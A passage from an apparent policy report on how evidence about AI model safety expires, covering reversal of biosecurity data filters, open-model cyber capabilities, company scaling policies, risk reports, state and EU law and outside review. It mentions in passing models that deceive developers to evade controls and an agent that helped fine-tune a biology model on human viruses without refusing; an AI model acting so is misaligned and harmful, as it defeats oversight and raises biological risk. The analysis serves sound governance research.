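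The cost of reversing the filter rises with model size. Between the two largest models, it rose roughly in proportion to the number of parameters. If that continued, reversing the filter in a trillion-parameter model would cost about $16,000 to $26,000. This is a very long extrapolation, but it suggests that filtering would stop a well-funded group only if the cost rose much faster than model size. For an ordinary language model with 6.9 billion parameters, Maiwald and colleagues put the cost of reversing a similar filter at under $100, assuming the attacker already had suitable data.

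Maiwald and colleagues trained each model only once, and they measured knowledge of viral proteins rather than the ability to cause harm. They didn't count the work of finding the missing data, although most of the protein data is public. They also didn't try attacks that might take fewer resources, such as giving the model the missing information while it is running.

A filter may also fail to remove the ability. OpenAI roughly halved the amount of some biological data used to train gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues found that the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, which had similar general ability but no such reduction. They suggested that an attacker might gain little by putting the data back. A developer therefore has to show that the filter made the model worse at the dangerous task, and then measure how hard that effect is to reverse.

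Better AI tools can make a training-data filter less effective long after a model's release. The developers of Evo 2, an open model trained on genetic sequences, left viruses that infect humans out of its training data. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes how a person without expertise in biology used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to fine-tune Evo 2 on those viruses in one weekend, without Claude ever refusing. Researchers had already shown that the filter was vulnerable, but now an amateur could exploit the weakness. GovAI thought the danger was probably low because other public models already outperformed Evo 2.

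How much a developer leaves out may affect how well the filter works. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* found that models could sometimes recover excluded knowledge quickly by generalising between species in the same genus. Maiwald and colleagues removed whole families of viruses, which are broader groups than genera, and found that their models mostly didn't learn a missing family from the others. Restricting access to a whole family's data might therefore make the filter harder to undo, but only if the data isn't already public.

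### Behaviour after someone else retrains the model

Anyone who can retrain a model can also change its dispositions. People have published "uncensored" versions of many open models, and someone could just as easily train a copy to deceive its users. Training a copy for one purpose can make it harmful in other ways, as the insecure-code experiment showed. The original developer's tests are poor evidence about retrained copies, even if the copies keep the model's name.

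Evidence about an unmodified copy can last longer than evidence about a hosted model, because nobody can update the copy without its owner's knowledge. A hospital, for example, can check its copy against the published original to confirm that it has the version the developer tested. If the hospital also keeps its instructions, tools and type of work the same, the old results should remain informative.

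The developer of a downloadable model usually can't see how people use their copies, so it can't build up a record of safe use or search old transcripts after an accident. It may never hear of a failure unless a user reports it. Outside researchers can partly make up for this by studying the model's parameters directly, which they can rarely do with closed models.

### What other models add to the argument

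An open model becomes less attractive to attackers as better ones appear. OpenAI found that on most of its biology tests, another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level. By April 2026, open models were well ahead of gpt-oss, so an attacker would have had little reason to choose it. Epoch AI gives gpt-oss-120b a score of about 141 on its general index of ability, against 152 for Moonshot AI's open model Kimi K2.6. Kimi K2.6 also scores higher than o3, the closed model OpenAI had used for comparison, which scores 147, although their uncertainty ranges overlap.

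Closed models are still ahead of open ones, which gives defenders time to prepare. AISI's 2025 trends report used other organisations' data to put the general gap at four to eight months. For hacking, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put the gap at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In October, Barry's *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* found a similar gap on Epoch AI's tests.

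The most recent comparison is in AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026). On three new simulated networks with stronger defences, Moonshot's latest open model did about as well as Mythos 5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5 in June, and the American government briefly restricted access to it that month. About five months later, in November, Moonshot published its model's weights, so anyone could download a model with similar results on these tests.

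An attacker who cares about cost per success may prefer an open model even if it is less capable. AISI paid $12.50 per task for Claude Opus 4.5 and an estimated 28 cents for the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro on tasks that both always solved. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, so a determined attacker might also narrow the gap in ability.

Defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix software flaws in the months in between. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, guesses that this work has accelerated, with more people and resources going into patching. But a fix can also help attackers by revealing the flaw. Epoch AI, in *Open-weight models*, reports that the open model GLM-5.3 turned Firefox security fixes into working exploits before users had received the update, at about $1,000 for each of six releases. The head start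 therefore helps defenders only if users also install the fixes.

The argument from other models is about added risk, the difference between the danger with the release and without it. This is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to publish one more model, but the total danger can grow even when every release adds little. Suppose each new open model increases the expected harm from open models by 10%. Each developer could truthfully say that its release made only a small difference, yet after ten releases the harm would be about 2.6 times as high. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

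The comparison also has to be with something attackers can use. A closed model with strong safeguards is a poor substitute for an open one, and the closed model's developer can withdraw it. The argument also doesn't apply well to a stolen frontier model, because there may be no equally capable open model for several months.

The risk that an open model adds can fall even as the evidence about its capabilities goes out of date. Suppose somebody invents a scaffold in 2027 that brings gpt-oss to High capability. OpenAI's finding that fine-tuning couldn't take the model that far would no longer be a reliable guide to what it can do. The release might still add almost no risk, because better open models would be available by then. But the same scaffold would probably work on those models too, so their developers would need to check whether their own evidence still held.

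## When do company policies and laws require the evidence to be renewed?

The developer of a hosted model can renew much of the evidence about it after release, but testing is expensive and may produce unwelcome results, so the developer always has a reason to delay. Several companies have therefore published rules about when they will reassess their models, and governments have added their own. Some rules set a fixed interval, such as six months, while others require a new assessment after a specified event, such as the release of a much stronger model.

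The best-known company rules are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. All three are voluntary.

### Counting computing power and months

The earliest versions of these policies tied retesting to growth in a model's effective compute. This measure combines computing power with algorithmic efficiency, so tripling both raises it ninefold. In September 2023, Anthropic promised to repeat its tests at every fourfold increase, and also every three months to catch gains from post-training enhancements. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, called for new tests at every doubling. Google DeepMind's, from May 2024, aimed for tests at every sixfold increase and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning.

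A growth trigger takes effect sooner when progress is faster. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) gives a ninefold increase in a year as an example of a baseline rate. At that rate, effective compute grows fourfold in about seven and a half months. If progress were twice as fast, the same growth would take less than four months.

But a released model can improve without further training. Davidson and colleagues estimated that most of the enhancements they reviewed improved performance by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would, so one good scaffold could take a model past the fourfold threshold in a day. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) counted such gains in calendar months because the company had no more precise way to measure their effect.

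The three-month interval was too short for good testing. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) admits that it finished one round of tests three days late while its teams refined their elicitation, and that some tests had lacked basic techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. In October 2024 it extended the interval to six months because the shorter one had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Less frequent but more thorough testing is probably better for evidence about capability limits, since a result from careful elicitation takes longer to go out of date.

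All three companies have since dropped these numbers. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) explains that models now often improve without a major training run, and that the company has built automated tests to keep up. Anthropic abandoned its fourfold rule when it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

### What the companies promise now

The table compares Anthropic's policy of July 2026 with OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's framework.

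| Company | Events that call for a new assessment | Due whatever happens |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Releasing a model significantly more capable than any it has publicly analysed, or deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research | A risk report every three to six months |
| OpenAI | A new frontier model, a large advance in agents, an update with unexpectedly large gains, or a change in deployment that makes earlier reports inapplicable | No fixed interval for a model |
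| Google DeepMind | A new frontier model, or a new version with meaningful new capabilities or materially better performance | A yearly update of the framework, but no fixed interval for a model |

None of the three specifies separate renewal intervals for capability limits, safeguards and dispositions. OpenAI does write separate reports on capabilities and safeguards, so it can renew one without the other. Anthropic promises to assess the threat of jailbreaks continually, through red-teaming, bounties and searches for criminal activity, but sets no deadline for publishing the results.

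Google DeepMind allows for the time between tests by setting an alert threshold below the dangerous level, low enough to give warning if a model might reach that level before the next round. This resembles the one-month forecast that Clymer and colleagues recommend for safeguards. The threshold depends on the company realistically estimating when the next round will be, and the framework gives no figure for the time between rounds.

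The events that require Anthropic to publish early involve new or more dangerous models. The company doesn't have to publish anything early if someone finds a universal jailbreak for an existing model or accidentally switches off a classifier. It generally reports such departures from its stated safeguards in the next risk report. For example, the contractor platforms had no biological classifiers until April 2026, and the public learned of this in August.

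The first trigger, as worded, also doesn't cover a new public model that behaves worse than its predecessors but is no more capable. Anthropic exceeds this minimum in practice by publishing a system card with test results for each new model family.

### Anthropic's risk reports

A risk report covers Anthropic's activities as a whole, including some models that only its own staff use. Since July 2026, each report has had a **coverage date**, the day up to which Anthropic commits to giving a complete account. This date can be at most 30 days before publication. Anthropic introduced it so that staff could write a thorough report without having to work in last-minute changes.

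Some delay is unavoidable in a document this long, but Anthropic's delay has become shorter. Its 2025 pilot report relied largely on evidence up to August 20 and came out in late October. Its August 2026 report covered events up to July 15 and came out on August 14, using the full 30 days. thezvi comments that a month's lag would have seemed fine a year earlier but now seems long.

The assessment also gets older while readers wait for the next one. If Anthropic takes the full six months, the next report will come out in mid-February 2027, when the July assessment will be seven months old. A failure that began on July 16 could go unreported until then without Anthropic breaking the schedule. If failures happened at random times and reports always came six months apart, the public would wait an average of about four months to learn of a failure.

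The system card for Claude Opus 5 is dated July 24, nine days after the coverage date and three weeks before the risk report came out. In the card, Anthropic argued that Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had rated as posing very low alignment risk, and that Opus 5 showed no new alignment problems. Three weeks later, the company raised its rating of misalignment risk to low. After that, anyone who read only the Opus 5 card would have seen an argument based on the old rating. The later card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 referred readers to the new one.

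For capability limits, a delay of this length matters little if the model stays the same and computing gets cheaper gradually. Under the earlier formula for hacking tasks, a two-hour time horizon would grow to about two and a half hours in seven months if prices halved every 13 months. A large price cut or a new scaffold could increase it far more in a day. The delay also mattered less for Opus 5 than it would have for a stronger model, because reassuring results for Fable 5 should mostly apply to a model that is no more capable.

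Safeguards can change a lot in a month. Anthropic released Fable 5, suspended it, built a new classifier and brought it back in 22 days, so all of this could have happened between a coverage date and publication. The relaxation of Fable 5's biology filters in August also came after July 15.

For dispositions, the effect of the gap depends on whether the model or its surroundings changed in that time. Even a carefully written Anthropic report on the models of July 15 could not have shown how Opus 5 would behave in the recreation of the Mythos 5 incident.

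Anthropic can include news from after the coverage date, and it did so in the August report. The company began searching its old transcripts for break-ins on July 23, and it raised the misalignment rating partly because of what it found. But Anthropic doesn't promise a complete account of events after the coverage date, and its fuller assessment of the incidents came out after the risk report.

A new report also might not contain new tests. Anthropic must give evaluation results for every model the report covers, but the policy sets no maximum age for those results. The February report used weapons-planning results from Opus 4 to help assess Opus 4.6. An outsider can easily check that a report is less than six months old, but has to look up each test to learn the age of the evidence.

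### What the law requires

Company frameworks predate most of the laws. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes the frameworks as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union. The laws make some of the companies' promises mandatory and leave others voluntary.

The EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2, 2025. Developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents without undue delay. The European Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act sets no interval for repeating the evaluations.

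The details are in the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, which the Commission published in July 2025. Signing the Code is voluntary. A company that signs can use it to show that it meets the Act, while a company that doesn't must show this in some other way. Signatories write a model report explaining why a model's risks are acceptable, and must update it if they have reason to think that explanation no longer holds. The Code gives examples of what could undermine it:

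- further training, new tools or more computing during use have materially changed what the model can do
- people are using the model differently or have built it into new systems
- a serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one
- new findings have cast doubt on the tests

This list fits the ways evidence expires better than any of the three company policies does. It covers an unchanged model that becomes more capable with a larger token budget, and the later discovery that a test was faulty. If the developer makes the change itself, it has to finish the new assessment before customers get the changed model.

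The Code also requires signatories to send the Commission's AI Office an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months. They can skip the update if the model's capabilities, dispositions and tools haven't changed, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. The first exemption suits evidence about dispositions better than evidence about safeguards, because safeguards can fail while the model stays the same. In that case, the duty to update depends entirely on someone noticing that the old explanation no longer holds.

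California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. Its fuller requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it and review it at least once a year. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments when they release a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. Every three months, unless they set another reasonable schedule, they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from models they use internally. The law requires no similar updates for a public model that hasn't changed, even if outsiders have found ways to get more capability from it.

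New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 both take effect at the start of 2027. The New York law will require large developers to publish safety frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes SB 315 as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

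Deadlines for reporting incidents are much shorter than those for routine reviews. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident after discovering it, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York will allow 72 hours. Under the EU Code, the first report is due within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of a model, ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

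These duties cover only part of what can go wrong with the evidence. A critical safety incident in California generally involves death, injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. A universal jailbreak that nobody has yet used to hurt anyone probably wouldn't count. The gap on the contractor platforms probably wouldn't either, unless it led to harm that Anthropic's investigation missed.

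California requires developers to follow their own frameworks, so it matters which document is the framework. Anthropic (2026) uses a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other regulations, and describes the Responsible Scaling Policy as voluntary. Missing the six-month deadline for a risk report would therefore break a public promise, but probably not California law. OpenAI (2026) similarly presents its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, as an explanation of how its practices fit the legal requirements, and says the Preparedness Framework is still the foundation for its own decisions.

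Anthropic's two documents also cover different dangers. The compliance framework includes cyberattacks, while the risk reports concentrate on misalignment, automated research, and chemical and biological weapons. thezvi finds it odd to leave hacking out of the main threats. Because of this omission, Anthropic's promise to reassess certain dangers every three to six months doesn't cover cyberattacks, for which capability evidence has been going out of date fastest.

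### Dates and triggers

Anyone can check whether a company has met a fixed deadline. If Anthropic hasn't published a risk report by mid-February 2027, it will have missed its deadline, and outsiders will be able to tell without access to the company's records. A trigger can bring a much faster response, but someone has to notice the event and decide that it counts as a trigger.

A review every six months could easily have come too late for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated August 7, OpenAI wrote that a few days of tests, together with expert assessments, had led it to conclude the night before that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities. Astra was still almost a month from release.

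The conditions were favourable because OpenAI was already testing a new model for this ability. Anthropic had more trouble with events it wasn't looking for. In a follow-up letter on Rep. Casar's website, members of Congress complained that a break-in from April 2026 had gone undetected for about three months.

A short legal deadline doesn't help until the developer notices the problem. California's 15-day deadline starts at discovery, New York's 72-hour deadline starts when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, and Anthropic's 30-day deadline for a dangerous internal model starts at the company's own determination. A developer that monitors its models poorly may therefore meet every deadline. If regulators also asked when the event happened, they could see how long each company takes to notice.

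Deciding whether an event counts can be as hard as noticing it, as with Anthropic's threshold for automated research. Under the second of its two tests, AI progress must be at least twice the fastest pace it has ever sustained over three or more model generations without much help from AI. It must also be plausible that automation is a large part of the reason, and further acceleration must look likely. No single evaluation can establish all of this. Anthropic clarified the definition in April 2026 and revised it again in July, and it acknowledges that the threshold has been difficult to apply.

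It is sensible to change a badly worded threshold, but a company that can do so at any time can also change a threshold to avoid crossing it. thezvi expects a frontier company to alter or ignore a threshold that a model has technically crossed if the model seems harmless, and to act on an obvious danger even if no threshold has been crossed. On that view, the company's judgement matters more than the threshold's wording. A plainer trigger, such as a large price cut, leaves the company less discretion but would cause some unnecessary reviews.

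Fixed dates and triggers work better together, and a simple formula shows how much each contributes. Suppose the developer notices a share q of failures promptly, after an average delay d, and finds the rest at the next scheduled review. If reviews come at intervals of T, a failure waits T/2 for the next one on average, so:

average delay = q × d + (1 − q) × T/2

If a developer notices 80% of failures after one week and finds the rest at reviews held every 26 weeks, the average delay is 3.4 weeks. Doubling the number of reviews cuts the delay to 2.1 weeks, and noticing 90% of failures after one week cuts it to 2.2. Better monitoring can therefore shorten the delay about as much as doubling the number of reviews, and it may cost less.

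The formula underestimates the wait because it assumes that a review finds every failure. Anthropic's February report, for example, missed the gap on the contractor platforms. If each review had only a 50% chance of finding a hidden failure, the average wait to find one would rise from 13 weeks to 39, and the overall average from 3.4 weeks to 8.6. Checking something the last review left out would help more than repeating the same review more often.

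### Outside review

Outside reviewers are more likely than a company's own staff to find what the company has left out, but their reviews usually come late. METR published its reviews of two parts of Anthropic's August report on October 20 and November 5, 97 and 113 days after the coverage date. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 four days after the second review. Reviews on this schedule come too late to catch a new jailbreak. They are more useful for finding mistakes that were there from the start, such as the faults METR found in Anthropic's staff survey, which matter just as much a few months later.

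Anthropic did not have to get either review. Its policy requires one only if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version leaves out information readers need to judge its conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose Anthropic's board, can also demand a review. thezvi notes that the Trust had not done so for the August report. When a full review is required, Anthropic must send the reviewers the report within a week of giving it to the board and ask them to publish their comments within 30 days of receiving the report.

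The reviewers' access improved between October and November. For the November review, METR saw extensive private data beyond the internal report that Jurkovic and colleagues had used. Anthropic could still remove confidential details, but METR had the right to disclose any removals and whether an important finding depended on the removed details. Reviewers with continuing access could also start work before a report is finished, which would shorten the delay.

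Signatories to the EU Code commit to having independent outside evaluators test their most capable models before release, with exceptions, such as when the company can't find a qualified evaluator. In Illinois, yearly audits won't begin until 2028, and the auditor will usually see a safeguard failure long after it happened. But the auditor could compare the company's records of incidents, updates and price changes with the assessments that followed.

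Anthropic already commissions an outside check, about once a year, of whether it has followed its policy's main procedures, such as publishing a risk report on time. The check doesn't cover whether Anthropic's conclusions were right. If Anthropic decides that a new model is not "significantly more capable" and so publishes no separate analysis, a reviewer would need to see the test results behind that decision to judge whether it was right.
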